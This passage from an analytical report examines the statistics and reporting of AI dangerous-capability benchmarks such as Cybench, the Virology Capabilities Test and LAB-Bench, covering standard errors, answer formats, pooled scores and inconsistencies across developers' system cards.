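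When comparing two models on these 40 tasks alone, only the variation between runs matters. But readers of system cards normally want to know which model is better at hacking, and then the error from the choice of tasks matters too. Benchmark tasks are not drawn at random. Cybench's come from four competitions and are not a fair sample of any larger pool. This is no reason to trust small gaps, because if the tasks are unrepresentative, the score may misstate general hacking ability by even more than the formula suggests.

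A result in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card shows the difference between error from having few attempts and error from having few test items. The UK AI Security Institute gave each model ten attempts at one simulated attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.6 Sol completed it seven times and GPT-5.5 twice. If the models were equally good at this simulation, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence that Sol is better at it is fairly strong but just misses the usual 5% standard. More attempts would settle which model is better on this network, but not whether Sol is better at attacking other networks, because the result covers only one.

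### How large a gap has to be

For a pass-or-fail test with one attempt per item, V_items and V_runs add up to s(1 − s), where s is the average score. The standard error is therefore the square root of s(1 − s)/n, which is largest when the average score is 50%.

The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For two models scoring near 50% on 40 items, each score has a standard error of about 7.9 points, and the gap has one of about 11.2. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time. The scores must therefore differ by about 22 points before a reader can tell the models apart at the 95% level.

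| Test | Items | Standard error at 50% | Gap needed near 50% | Gap needed near 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | 7.9 points | 21.9 points | 17.5 points |
| ProtocolQA, OpenAI's version | 108 | 4.8 points | 13.3 points | 10.7 points |
| Virology test, smaller published count | 322 | 2.8 points | 7.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Virology test, OpenAI's set | 350 | 2.7 points | 7.4 points | 5.9 points |
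| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 points | 6.2 points | 5.0 points |

RE-Bench is missing because this formula does not apply to the graded results of its seven tasks. The figures assume one attempt per item, so averaging several attempts would lower them somewhat.

Many gaps that look meaningful are smaller than these values. According to xAI, Grok 4 solved 43% of Cybench and Grok 4.20 later solved 53%. That ten-point gap is less than one standard error of the difference, though Grok 4.20 may well be better at hacking. The four models that Anthropic listed between 79.6% and 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified are even harder to tell apart.

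Even if two models truly differ by 22 points, noise will push the measured gap below the 22-point threshold for significance about half the time. The true gap has to be about 31 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. A finding of "no significant difference" on Cybench is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally capable.

The same caution applies to scores near a threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 tasks in Anthropic's hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, just under the threshold of 22.5. Even with ten attempts per task, the standard error is probably two or three tasks, so the result can't show whether the model would solve more than half of all tasks of that kind.

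All this assumes that the items are independent, and often they are not. OpenAI's in-house troubleshooting test has 156 questions, three on each of 52 laboratory protocols. A model that understands a protocol will tend to get all three right. For Sol's score of 48%, the standard error is 4.0 points if the answers to the three questions are independent, and 6.9 points if the model always gets all three right or all three wrong. Miller recommends a formula for the standard error that accounts for the correlation between related items. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, using this formula tripled the standard error.

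The simple formula is also unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that it usually makes error bars far too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. It fails most clearly on perfect scores. If a model solves 40 out of 40 items, s(1 − s) is zero, so the formula gives an error of zero. A simple Bayesian method, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, gives a range from 91% to 99.9%. The UK AI Security Institute's result for GPT-5.6 Sol on expert-level hacking tasks, 95.0% ± 9.8%, has a milder form of the problem, since its range extends above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods and some non-Bayesian alternatives, and supply free code for the Bayesian ones.

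### Comparing two models item by item

The 22-point figure is calculated as if the two scores came from different sets of items. If both models attempted the same 40 items, a reader can estimate the difference between the models more precisely with a paired comparison, which subtracts one model's result from the other's on each item. Some items are hard for every model, and a test that happens to contain many of them lowers both scores. Subtracting item by item removes this shared effect.

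Suppose Model C solves 24 of 40 items and Model D solves 18. The gap is 15 points. These totals are compatible with very different results underneath:

| | If D solves nothing that C misses | If the successes overlap as chance would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve it | 18 items | 11 items |
| Only C solves it | 6 items | 13 items |
| Only D solves it | 0 items | 7 items |
| Neither solves it | 16 items | 9 items |
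| Standard error of the gap | 5.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Distinguishable at 95%? | Yes | No |

Items that both models solve, or that both fail, give no information about which model is better. In the left-hand column, only C solves the other six items, which would be unlikely if the models were equally good. In the right-hand column, only C solves 13 of the other 20 items and only the other model solves 7, a difference that often occurs by chance. The published percentages are 60% and 45% in both cases.

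If two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of ρ across the items, pairing the scores by item multiplies the variance of the gap by 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the gap needed to distinguish the models on 40 items falls from about 22 points to about 15.5. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it takes no extra runs, and he expects some positive correlation even between unrelated models.

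A small test is still imprecise with pairing. Miller calculates that with a correlation of 0.5, a test needs about 969 items to detect a true gap of three points 80% of the time. The arithmetic seems to contain a slip, because pairing halves the variance in this example by Miller's formula, but the calculation reduces it by only a third. The corrected number is about 727, still far more than the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified. Repeated attempts also help. For 40 items with p spread evenly and the same correlation, the smallest true gap that a paired test can detect 80% of the time falls from 29 points with one attempt per item to 15 with ten.

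A paired comparison requires each model's result on each item, not just the overall percentages in two system cards. For Cybench, item-level results are public for eight older models, including those that Zhang and colleagues ran with different tools. With partial credit for intermediate questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest average, 25.7%, followed by OpenAI's o1-preview with 22.3%, and anyone can check which of the 40 items they differ on. Developers could publish item-level results even for a private test, such as the virology one, by numbering the items and keeping the questions secret.

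## The Virology Capabilities Test

A typical question in the Virology Capabilities Test describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Published scores range from 19% to 71%, partly because the models differ and partly because testers used different answer formats, different sets of questions, or only the questions without images.

### How SecureBio wrote the questions

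SecureBio wanted to test what virologists learn in the lab and rarely write down. It recruited question writers by email and at a virology conference, and required them to have at least a year of graduate-level research experience. They averaged just under six years. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 of these experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. Finally, non-experts tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio discarded the ones they got right. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

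SecureBio left general molecular and cell biology out of the test, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The questions cover standard methods that researchers use every day for beneficial work. A high score therefore shows troubleshooting skill that could help a legitimate scientist as much as an attacker.

Small details of marking can affect scores in multiple-response, SecureBio's recommended format, even though it gives no partial credit. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the company's first open-weight model, describes one case. The standard prompt showed models a template for their answer, and some models copied a dollar sign from it. The marking software then treated a clear answer as missing. Reflection AI removed the dollar signs before marking, but a tester who missed the problem would have scored those models too low.

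### Why experts scored only 22.1%

The experts averaged 22.1% on questions from the areas each claimed to know best, which is surprisingly low for a test that virologists wrote.

The marking rule explains much of this. If a person judges each statement correctly with probability q, independently of the others, their chance of full credit on a question with m statements is q^m. With seven statements, someone who judges about 81% of statements correctly gets full credit on about 23% of questions, and someone who judges about 91% correctly gets it on about 52%. So the experts probably knew much more than their score suggests, and a model that scores 52% may be only modestly better than they are at judging individual statements.

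The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concludes that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying the consensus of their field. Models may do better because they have trained on the writing of many experts. Some answers in the key may also be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the key, and began to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

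SecureBio also compared each model with each expert on the questions that the expert had answered. This is fairer than comparing a model's score on the whole test with the experts' 22.1%, because each expert answered only part of it. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the 36 virologists (all but two), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 81% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 75%. The first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before the test came out.

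### The versions in use

OpenAI and Google DeepMind first used an early, single-select version of the test. Reed and colleagues note that its questions differed slightly from those in the final version. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* and its GPT-5.6 card, published over a year later, both give the number of questions as 350, so the company probably kept the early questions and changed only the format.

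| Version | Questions | Format | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 350 in OpenAI's run | Single-select | OpenAI for o3, Google DeepMind for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI's 2026 version | 350 | Multiple-response | OpenAI for GPT-5.6 |
| Original release, 2025 | 322 | Multiple-response | SecureBio |
| Text-only part of the original | 101 | Not stated by xAI | xAI for Grok 4 |
| Text-only part of the July 2026 revision | 107 of 279 | Multiple-response | Reflection AI for Beam |

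VCT-V2, the July 2026 revision, has 43 fewer questions than the original but six more text-only questions. SecureBio must therefore have added or rewritten some questions as well as removed others, so scores on the two versions are not interchangeable.

A text-only score doesn't measure how well a model reads images, which most of the original questions require. Human experts scored 21.1% on the text-only part of VCT-V2 and 22.1% on the full original, so they seem to find the text-only questions about as hard as the rest. But the text-only part could be much easier for a model that reads images badly.

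Testers also score refusals differently from one another. SecureBio uses refusal-corrected scores to rank models that refuse a lot, as some do on its other tests, while Reflection AI counts a refusal on the virology test as a wrong answer. If a model refused a tenth of the questions and got half of the full set right, the first method would give 55.6% and the second 50%, a larger gap than many of those between competing models.

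The names can also confuse readers. OpenAI calls the test "Multimodal troubleshooting virology" in its o3 card. xAI reports results on both the Virology Capabilities Test and a separate in-house test called "Biosecurity VCT". Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the first and 47.8% on the second.

### How much guessing helps

The answer format greatly affects how many points a model can get by guessing. In the table, a single-select question has as many options as the multiple-response question has statements, and a multiple-response guesser picks at random from all non-empty selections.

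| Statements or options | Guessing, single-select | Guessing, multiple-response | Multiple-response, if right about 90% of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.0% | 6.7% | 66% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 0.8% | 48% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 35% |
| Average, if spread evenly from 4 to 10 | 15.7% | 1.9% | 49% |

On these assumptions, guessing earns about eight times as much credit in the single-select format as in the multiple-response format. But as the last column shows, a model that judges nine in ten statements correctly still fails about half the multiple-response questions, because one mistake loses all the credit for a question.

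Guessing can explain much of the difference in scores between the formats. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, the average human score of 40% that OpenAI reports on the single-select version corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers, close to the 22.1% that experts scored in the multiple-response format. o3's single-select score of 59% corresponds to knowing 45%, close to the 43.8% it scored in SecureBio's multiple-response run. OpenAI does not say how many options it used, so the close match may be partly luck.

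### The tie between o1 and o3

The same formula fails for o1, which OpenAI released four months before o3. In its April 2025 card for o3, OpenAI reported a single-select score of 59% for both models. SecureBio later ran both in its multiple-response format, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology.

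Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated. But it would be odd for a test to stop separating models at 59%, unless many of the remaining questions had bad answer keys or were far too hard for both models.

Guessing and chance offer a simpler explanation. With four options, guessing shrinks a nine-point difference in knowledge to about seven points in the score, because the weaker model guesses on more questions. Chance could then hide the remaining difference, since two scores near 59% on 350 questions have to differ by about seven points before a reader can tell the models apart.

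The multiple-response gap is uncertain. If the two sets of results were independent, a mismatch this large between the formats would occur by chance about one time in six. They are not fully independent, since most of the questions are probably the same, so chance is a weaker explanation than that figure suggests. The format probably did hide a real improvement, but one pair of models is not enough to determine how much of the tie it caused.

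SecureBio also used the final questions, and the two testers may have counted attempts differently. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists multiple-choice biology questions as scored by consensus@32, which takes the most common of 32 answers. The entry appears to describe OpenAI's card for o3, because it also lists pass@12 for hacking exercises, as that card does. Consensus scoring helps a model whose answers to a question vary but are most often right, so it would have narrowed the gap if o1's answers varied more than o3's.

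The tie probably did not change OpenAI's safety conclusion, since o3 beat the human average in both formats. But it hid how quickly the models were improving, which was important in a card that warned of "rapidly increasing capability" in biology.

The format also affected how GPT-4o, an older model, compared with people. OpenAI reports that it beat the human average on the single-select version. On the multiple-response version, TakeOverBench lists it at 19%, slightly below the experts' 22.1%.

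### The published scores

The newest scores for OpenAI's and xAI's models come from several documents, including SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). In the table, "original" means SecureBio's 2025 release. SecureBio does not specify which version of the test it used for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it tested the model before VCT-V2 came out.

| Model | Tester | Score | Questions and format | Human score beside it |
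|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3 | OpenAI | 59% each | Early version, single-select | 40%, average |
| o1 | SecureBio | 35% | Original, multiple-response | 22.1%, average |
| o3 | SecureBio | 43.8% | Original, multiple-response | 22.1%, average |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SecureBio | 37.6% | Original, multiple-response | 22.1%, average |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | SecureBio | 33.6% | Original, multiple-response | 22.1%, average |
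| Grok 4, by API | xAI | 60% | Text-only, format not stated | 22.1%, average |
| Grok 4, on the web | xAI | 71% | Text-only, format not stated | 22.1%, average |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | SecureBio | 52.0% ± 0.3% | Original, multiple-response | Above every expert |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | About 54% without the Codex harness | Probably original, multiple-response | Above every expert |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 55.5% | 350 questions, multiple-response | 31%, 80th percentile |
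| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 65.5% | Described as multimodal, format not stated | None |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 67.4% | Described as multimodal, format not stated | None |
| Beam | Reflection AI | 52% | Text-only part of VCT-V2, multiple-response | 21.1%, average |

TakeOverBench lists later Claude models at 31% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 40% (Sonnet 4.5), 43% (Opus 4.1) and 48% (Opus 4.5). It also lists OpenAI's o4-mini at 37% and GPT-4.5 Preview at 28%. It cites the April 2025 paper on the test as its source, but three of those Claude models came out months after the paper. The figures may well be right, but it is unclear who ran the models or how.

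SecureBio reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every expert and that the GPT-5.5 checkpoint was the second. GPT-5.5 had the higher overall score of the two, so the comparison with experts no longer distinguishes the best models. In Reflection AI's comparison of 13 models on the text-only questions, Meta's Muse Glimmer scored below Beam's 52%.

### Which scores can be compared

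SecureBio's own runs are the safest to compare, provided it ran the test in much the same way each time. Without results for each question, two models' scores on the original 322 questions need to differ by roughly seven and a half points to show that one model is better. By that standard, o3 is better than o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5.5's lead over o3 is barely large enough. The six-point gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is too small, as is the two-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, even though Sol set a new record.

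Reflection AI also controlled its comparison well, running every model three times at that model's highest reasoning effort and with the same output limit. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5%, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 52%, and Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 with 50.5%. But the test has only 107 questions, so even with three attempts per question, two models probably need to be about ten points apart before we can conclude that one is better. The order of these six models could easily change on another set of similar questions.

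xAI's scores can't be used to rank Grok against other companies' models. Grok 4.6 is about 12 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is much more than chance would normally produce, but xAI does not state the format, the number of questions or the number of attempts.

Grok 4's score suggests that xAI may have used the easier, single-select format. The model scored 60% by API in August 2025, which is higher than any of the 13 models in Reflection AI's text-only comparison more than a year later and almost the same as the single-select scores of o1 and o3. If xAI did use single-select, the comparable human score would be about 40%, and xAI's comparison with 22.1% greatly exaggerates the model's lead over experts. Grok models may instead be unusually good at this test. xAI could resolve the uncertainty by stating which format it used.

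Even xAI's two scores for Grok 4, one for the web version and one for the API version, are 11 points apart. xAI removed its safeguards for both runs and does not explain the difference. The web version may have had tools that the API version lacked, such as search. If so, how a model is deployed can affect its score more than replacing it with its successor. Grok 4.6 beat Grok 4.5 by 1.9 points, a gain that xAI calls small.

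xAI has also drawn different conclusions as its scores have risen. In 2025 it described Grok 4's performance as superhuman and added filters against biological weapons. In 2026 xAI reported a score of 67.4% for Grok 4.6 and judged that the model was below its safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge that can help or harm. It gives no threshold for the virology test, so a reader can't check that judgement against the score.

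### What the ± 0.3 covers

SecureBio reports a score of 52.0% ± 0.3% for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint, based on at least ten runs, but does not define the ±. The ± almost certainly covers only the variation between runs on the same questions. With ten runs of 322 questions, a standard error that also covered the choice of questions would be at least 0.9 points, however the correct answers were distributed. It would probably be about 2.6 points here, because such a small ± implies that the model got nearly the same questions right in each run.

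GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of about two points over GPT-5.5 looks decisive if run-to-run error is the only error considered. The lead is only about half a standard error when the scores are used to estimate ability at virology troubleshooting in general.

The ± also leaves out errors in the answer key and any change in score from a different prompt, harness or format. OpenAI is more open about this limit in its o3 card, where it warns that its confidence intervals capture variation between attempts but not all the variation between problems, and that they can be too narrow on small tests.

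### Whether the test predicts help in the laboratory

Ho and Berg consider the virology test substantially more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. Its questions come from problems that virologists have faced. In LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA, models must find errors that the benchmark's makers inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz. SecureBio's process for writing and filtering the virology questions supports this ranking, at least among tests whose methods are public.

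Ho and Berg still doubt that a high score means a model would help an amateur. One reason is that some laboratory skills are physical and learned by doing, so a written test can't measure them. An attacker also needs equipment and a place to work. Ho and Berg think critics may overstate the importance of physical skill, since experts don't seem to consider it clearly more important than other obstacles, but they conclude that only studies in real laboratories could answer the objection.

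Another problem is that the questions include work a real user would have to do. An expert has already decided which details matter, described them clearly and often supplied the right image, but a novice may leave out the one detail that would reveal the problem. The model also has to recognise true statements in a list, whereas a real user needs it to produce the explanation. SecureBio accepts that asking such questions takes some expertise, but replies that tutorials, manuals and AI models can bring people to the point where they need an expert, and that the test covers what happens next. This is a reasonable defence of the test's subject, but it doesn't show that a novice could describe a failed experiment well enough to get good advice. The questions can also be asked in an open-ended format, which would at least remove the list of statements.

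SecureBio's conversations with GPT-5.5 show that a model can score above every expert and still be unreliable. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning two pre-release versions of the model. They were impressed by its reasoning and experimental plans, but SecureBio also reports that it sometimes made claims that the paper it cited did not support. In one case it kept defending its mistake until an expert pointed it out, which a novice probably could not have done.

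A model's rank on this test does not even reliably predict its rank on similar written tests. In Reflection AI's comparison, Beam tied for third on virology, came first on SecureBio's test about human pathogens and came eighth on its test of molecular biology. Chance explains some of these differences, because many of the gaps between scores are small. Still, if a model's rank can change this much between tests with the same format and maker, its rank on the virology test is weak evidence of how much it would help in a laboratory.

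SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took part whether a model that performed this well would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. They all said they were not using language models in their work.

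## LAB-Bench and its subsets

LAB-Bench covers much more of biology than the virology test, from reading papers to planning experiments with DNA. It has eight subsets, and developers choose which to use. For example, the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both include LAB-Bench, but they use different subsets, with no questions in common.

### What the subsets test

Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, the documentation for a ready-made version that runs in the Inspect framework, lists the number of public questions in each subset.

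| Subset | Public questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | 199 | Recall and reason about findings in research papers |
| SuppQA | 82 | Find information in the supplementary files of a paper |
| FigQA | 181 | Interpret a scientific figure from an image |
| TableQA | 244 | Interpret a table from an image |
| DbQA | 520 | Find specific entries in biological databases |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Troubleshoot a laboratory protocol that contains an error |
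| SeqQA | 600 | Understand and manipulate DNA and protein sequences |
| Cloning Scenarios | 33 | Work through multi-step problems about assembling and copying DNA |

All 1,967 questions are multiple choice. FutureHouse withheld a small part of the set so that models could not train on it. The withheld questions also allow a check for contamination, because a model that has memorised the public questions should do noticeably worse on the withheld ones. Developers can download only the public part, so they can't run this check without FutureHouse's help.

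Some subsets were hard at first for reasons that had little to do with biology. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a successor to the test, notes that the database questions were among the most difficult because models had little access to search tools when LAB-Bench came out. Software for handling DNA would have helped with many of the sequence questions. Scores on both subsets therefore depend heavily on which tools the tester allows.

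FutureHouse also collected human scores, and the cloning score is the most doubtful. A trained molecular biologist would probably need more than ten minutes per question, and Laurent and colleagues repeat the original paper's warning about the human testing on this subset. The subset is also so small that two scores near 50% must differ by about 24 points before a reader can distinguish the difference from chance variation.

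### Accuracy, precision and coverage

Every question includes the option "Insufficient information", which lets a model decline to answer. Inspect Evals reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- Coverage is the share of questions on which it does not choose "Insufficient information".
- Precision is the share of correct answers among the questions that count towards coverage.

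Accuracy is precision multiplied by coverage, so a model can raise its accuracy by guessing, without knowing any more biology. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and has no idea about the rest, each of which has four options. If it guesses on those, it will get about 62 right in total, so its accuracy and precision will both be about 62%. If it declines to answer them, its accuracy will fall to 50% but its precision will rise to 100%.

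Precision probably deserves more attention than developers give it in their reports. A novice who gets a confident wrong answer may lose weeks in the laboratory, so a model that declines to answer when it doesn't know is more useful than its accuracy implies. But precision alone is misleading, since a model could reach 100% by answering only the three easiest questions. Readers need any two of accuracy, precision and coverage. xAI reports only accuracy for its LAB-Bench results.

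Precision resembles a refusal-corrected score because both leave out questions the model didn't answer. But picking "Insufficient information" indicates uncertainty, whereas a model may refuse a question it could have answered correctly.

### Which subsets developers run

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and the later card for GPT-5.6 include only one LAB-Bench subset, the rewritten ProtocolQA. Laurent and colleagues report that OpenAI was already using an open-ended version in 2024. Other developers have changed which subsets they include from one model to the next.

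| Card | FigQA | ProtocolQA | SeqQA | Cloning Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | No | Open-ended only | No | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | No | Open-ended only | No | No |
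| xAI, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, July and August 2026 | No | In a pooled score, and open-ended | In a pooled score | In a pooled score |

None of these cards includes LitQA2, SuppQA, TableQA or DbQA, which together make up more than half of the public questions. These four subsets mostly test whether a model can find and read information. The omission makes sense, because developers who worry about weapons are more interested in whether a model can help someone do lab work, but it means that "LAB-Bench" in these cards never refers to the whole test.

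Between April and July 2026, xAI dropped the figure questions, added the sequence questions and merged three subsets into one number, so readers can't use LAB-Bench to measure progress from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.5.

### How a pooled score can reverse a ranking

xAI calls its merged number "LAB-Bench practical MCQ" and describes it as a test of protocol, sequence and cloning reasoning. Grok 4.5 scored 71.1%, according to xAI, and Grok 4.6 scored 80.7%, according to xAI. The company does not explain how it weights the subsets. If every public question counts equally, SeqQA makes up 81% of the score, ProtocolQA 15% and Cloning Scenarios 4%. If xAI averages the three subset scores, each makes up a third.

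The choice can decide which model comes out ahead, as these invented results show:

| | Questions | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 65 correct (60%) | 92 correct (85%) |
| SeqQA | 600 | 540 correct (90%) | 474 correct (79%) |
| Cloning Scenarios | 33 | 17 correct (52%) | 26 correct (79%) |
| Pooled, every question counts equally | 741 | 83.9% | 79.9% |
| Pooled, every subset counts equally | 741 | 67.2% | 81.0% |

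Model F is far better at protocols and cloning, but Model E scores four points higher overall when every question counts equally, because most of the questions are about sequences and Model E is better at those. Model F is more worrying for a safety team that cares about failed experiments, but a score pooled by question hides this.

A model can even score higher than another on every subset but lower overall. Suppose another developer runs only 100 of the 600 sequence questions. Its Model G gets 67 protocol questions right (62%), 92 sequence questions (92%) and 18 cloning questions (55%), so it beats Model E on all three subsets. But its pooled score is 177 out of 241, or 73.4%, more than ten points below Model E's. This is called Simpson's paradox, and it happens here because the sequence questions, on which both models score highest, are a smaller share of Model G's test.

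The weighting also affects which subsets could explain Grok's gain of 9.6 points. If every public question counts equally, most of the gain must have come from sequences, because protocols and cloning make up so little of the score that they would both have to rise by about 50 points to produce all of it. If each subset counts for a third, ten more correct answers about cloning would produce the whole gain. xAI could remove the ambiguity by publishing the three subset scores.

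### The open-ended ProtocolQA scores

OpenAI and xAI both report scores on a test called "ProtocolQA Open-Ended". OpenAI reported 43.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and five days later xAI reported 87.0% for Grok 4.5. Grok 4.6 then scored 79.6%, which is 36 points higher than Sol and a far larger gap than chance would normally produce on 108 questions.

| | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | GPT-5.6 Sol 43.5% | Grok 4.5 87.0%, Grok 4.6 79.6% |
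| Questions | 108 | Not stated |
| What the model has to do | Explain how to fix a procedure, given the bad result | Identify the single most important mistake in a protocol |
| Expert score | 54% at the 80th percentile | None |
| Marker and marking rules | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tools | No browsing for Codex models; not stated for GPT-5.6 | Not stated for this test |

xAI probably started from the same questions as OpenAI. Its two scores are exactly what a model would get for 94 and 86 correct answers out of 108, which is the size of the public ProtocolQA subset. Two arbitrary percentages would both fit a test of that length only about 1% of the time, although a set of 54 questions would fit as well. OpenAI's 43.5% corresponds to 47 correct answers.

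The tasks still seem to differ. If a protocol's incubation temperature is far too high, a model can identify the mistake by replying that the incubation is too hot, but a strict marker might not accept this as a fix unless the model also gives the right temperature. xAI's request for a single mistake may also help Grok. Laurent and colleagues found that models tend to suggest several changes unless told otherwise, and a marker might reject a list even when it includes the right change.

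Access to tools could affect scores even more. OpenAI's questions use well-known published protocols, so a model with web search could find the original protocol and see what was changed. OpenAI turned off browsing for its Codex models to prevent this contamination. xAI describes its biology tasks as "open-ended and tool-using", but that phrase also covers a computational biology test for which it definitely turned tools on, so it is unclear whether Grok could search during ProtocolQA. The original multiple-choice questions have also been public since 2024, and any of these models may have been trained on them.

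Refusals are an unlikely explanation. xAI removed its safeguards for the test, and the models in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card fully or partially refused less than 4% of items.

Sol's score on OpenAI's in-house troubleshooting test suggests that something about the company's version of ProtocolQA is unusually hard for models. The in-house test uses unpublished protocols and subtler errors, and OpenAI reports that the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4% on it and Sol scored 48.0%. As expected, experts found ProtocolQA easier than the in-house test, but Sol did slightly worse on ProtocolQA. The comparison is rough because different experts took the two tests, only 19 for one and 12 for the other, but strict marking of answers that list several changes would produce this pattern.

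OpenAI has also changed how it describes the expert score. In February 2026 it called 54% the "consensus expert baseline" and said the median expert scored 42%. In July it called the same 54% the performance of an 80th-percentile expert. A consensus score normally combines many people's answers, while a percentile ranks one person among them, so the two scores would match only by coincidence. In the February card, OpenAI also said every model scored below 42%, which conflicts with the 43.8% sometimes quoted for GPT-5.3-Codex. Either that figure is wrong or OpenAI carried over the statement about the models from an earlier card.

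Grok may well be better than Sol at troubleshooting protocols, but these scores can't establish that, because differences in wording, marking and tools could each account for a large part of the gap. Either company could settle much of the question by running its own model with the other's prompt and marking rules.

It matters whether OpenAI and xAI ran the same test, because they use the results differently. OpenAI uses 54% as a risk threshold, and Sol scored below it. Grok 4.6 would exceed that threshold by more than 25 points if its score came from the same test. xAI gives no threshold, but treats a strong result as a sign of "broad scientific competence" and a reason for review.

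Comparing Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.5 is safer, assuming xAI kept its method the same. The newer model got eight fewer questions right, a difference of about one and a half standard errors, so it may be just as good. xAI's pooled score rose over the same period, which is consistent with a gain on sequences rather than protocols.

### LABBench2

Laurent and colleagues made LABBench2 because models were approaching or passing human scores on parts of the original LAB-Bench. The new version has 1,912 tasks, mostly with open answers, and they are closer to what researchers do than the original's tasks.

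| Area | LAB-Bench | LABBench2 |
|---|---|---|
| Figures and tables | The model sees an image | 201 questions in three versions: the model gets an image, the whole paper, or nothing and has to find the paper |
| Protocols | Multiple-choice questions about an error | 125 open questions on longer protocols, some of them unpublished |
| Sequences | The sequence is in the prompt | 400 questions; the sequence is in the prompt or a file, or the model has to find it |
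| Cloning | Multiple-choice questions about a scenario | 14 tasks in which the model designs the whole procedure |
| Databases | 520 public questions | 86 questions about more specialised entries |
| New areas | None | Patents, clinical trials, and why experts excluded a study from a review |

Open-ended answers are harder to grade, especially when many answers are right. For example, a researcher can often copy the same stretch of DNA with many different pairs of primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts. LABBench2 simulates the copying reaction with the model's primers and checks the result. This is more reliable than asking another model to judge the answer, but it only works where software can run the check.

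Laurent and colleagues report that accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. The same models were tested on both, so the difference shows that LABBench2 is harder.

Part of the fall comes from removing the answer options. If a model scores 80% on four-option questions and guesses whenever it doesn't know, it knows about 73% of the answers, so its score would fall by about 7 points on open questions. A model that scores 60% would lose about 13. Even the larger figure is half of the smallest fall that Laurent and colleagues report, so the more realistic tasks must account for much of the difference. But they changed the questions, the format and the materials at once, so the totals aren't enough to work out how much each change contributed.

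The figure and table questions allow a cleaner comparison because each comes in three versions. Models did well when they received the image, worse when they had to find the figure in a full paper, and worst when they also had to find the paper. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding information. This difficulty matters to a company building an automated scientist, but it is weak evidence that a model can't help someone make biological weapons, since a person can find the paper and paste in the figure.

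The choice of version also makes LABBench2 scores easy to misread. FigQA2, the new figure test, uses the hardest version by default, so a developer who supplied the images would report a much higher score under the same name. How a model receives DNA sequences also affects its score. With tools, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better on cloning when the sequences came in a file. GPT-5.2 Pro could not accept the relevant file types through OpenAI's interface, which lowered its score.

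The scores are less precise than the number of tasks suggests. The 400 sequence questions come from 20 templates with 20 variants each. If a model got either every variant of a template right or every variant wrong, the standard error for a score near 50% would be about 11 percentage points instead of 2.5. Laurent and colleagues also found that models were much better at some of these templates than others, so the overall sequence score doesn't show a model's specific weaknesses.

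Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* describes a rerun of six parts of the benchmark with GPT-5.2 in June 2026. All six scores were within one standard error of the original results, which suggests that testers can reproduce LABBench2 scores when they match the set-up. GPT-5.2 scored 79.9% on the literature questions with tools and 5.8% on the database questions without them, so a developer's average score would depend mostly on which parts it included.

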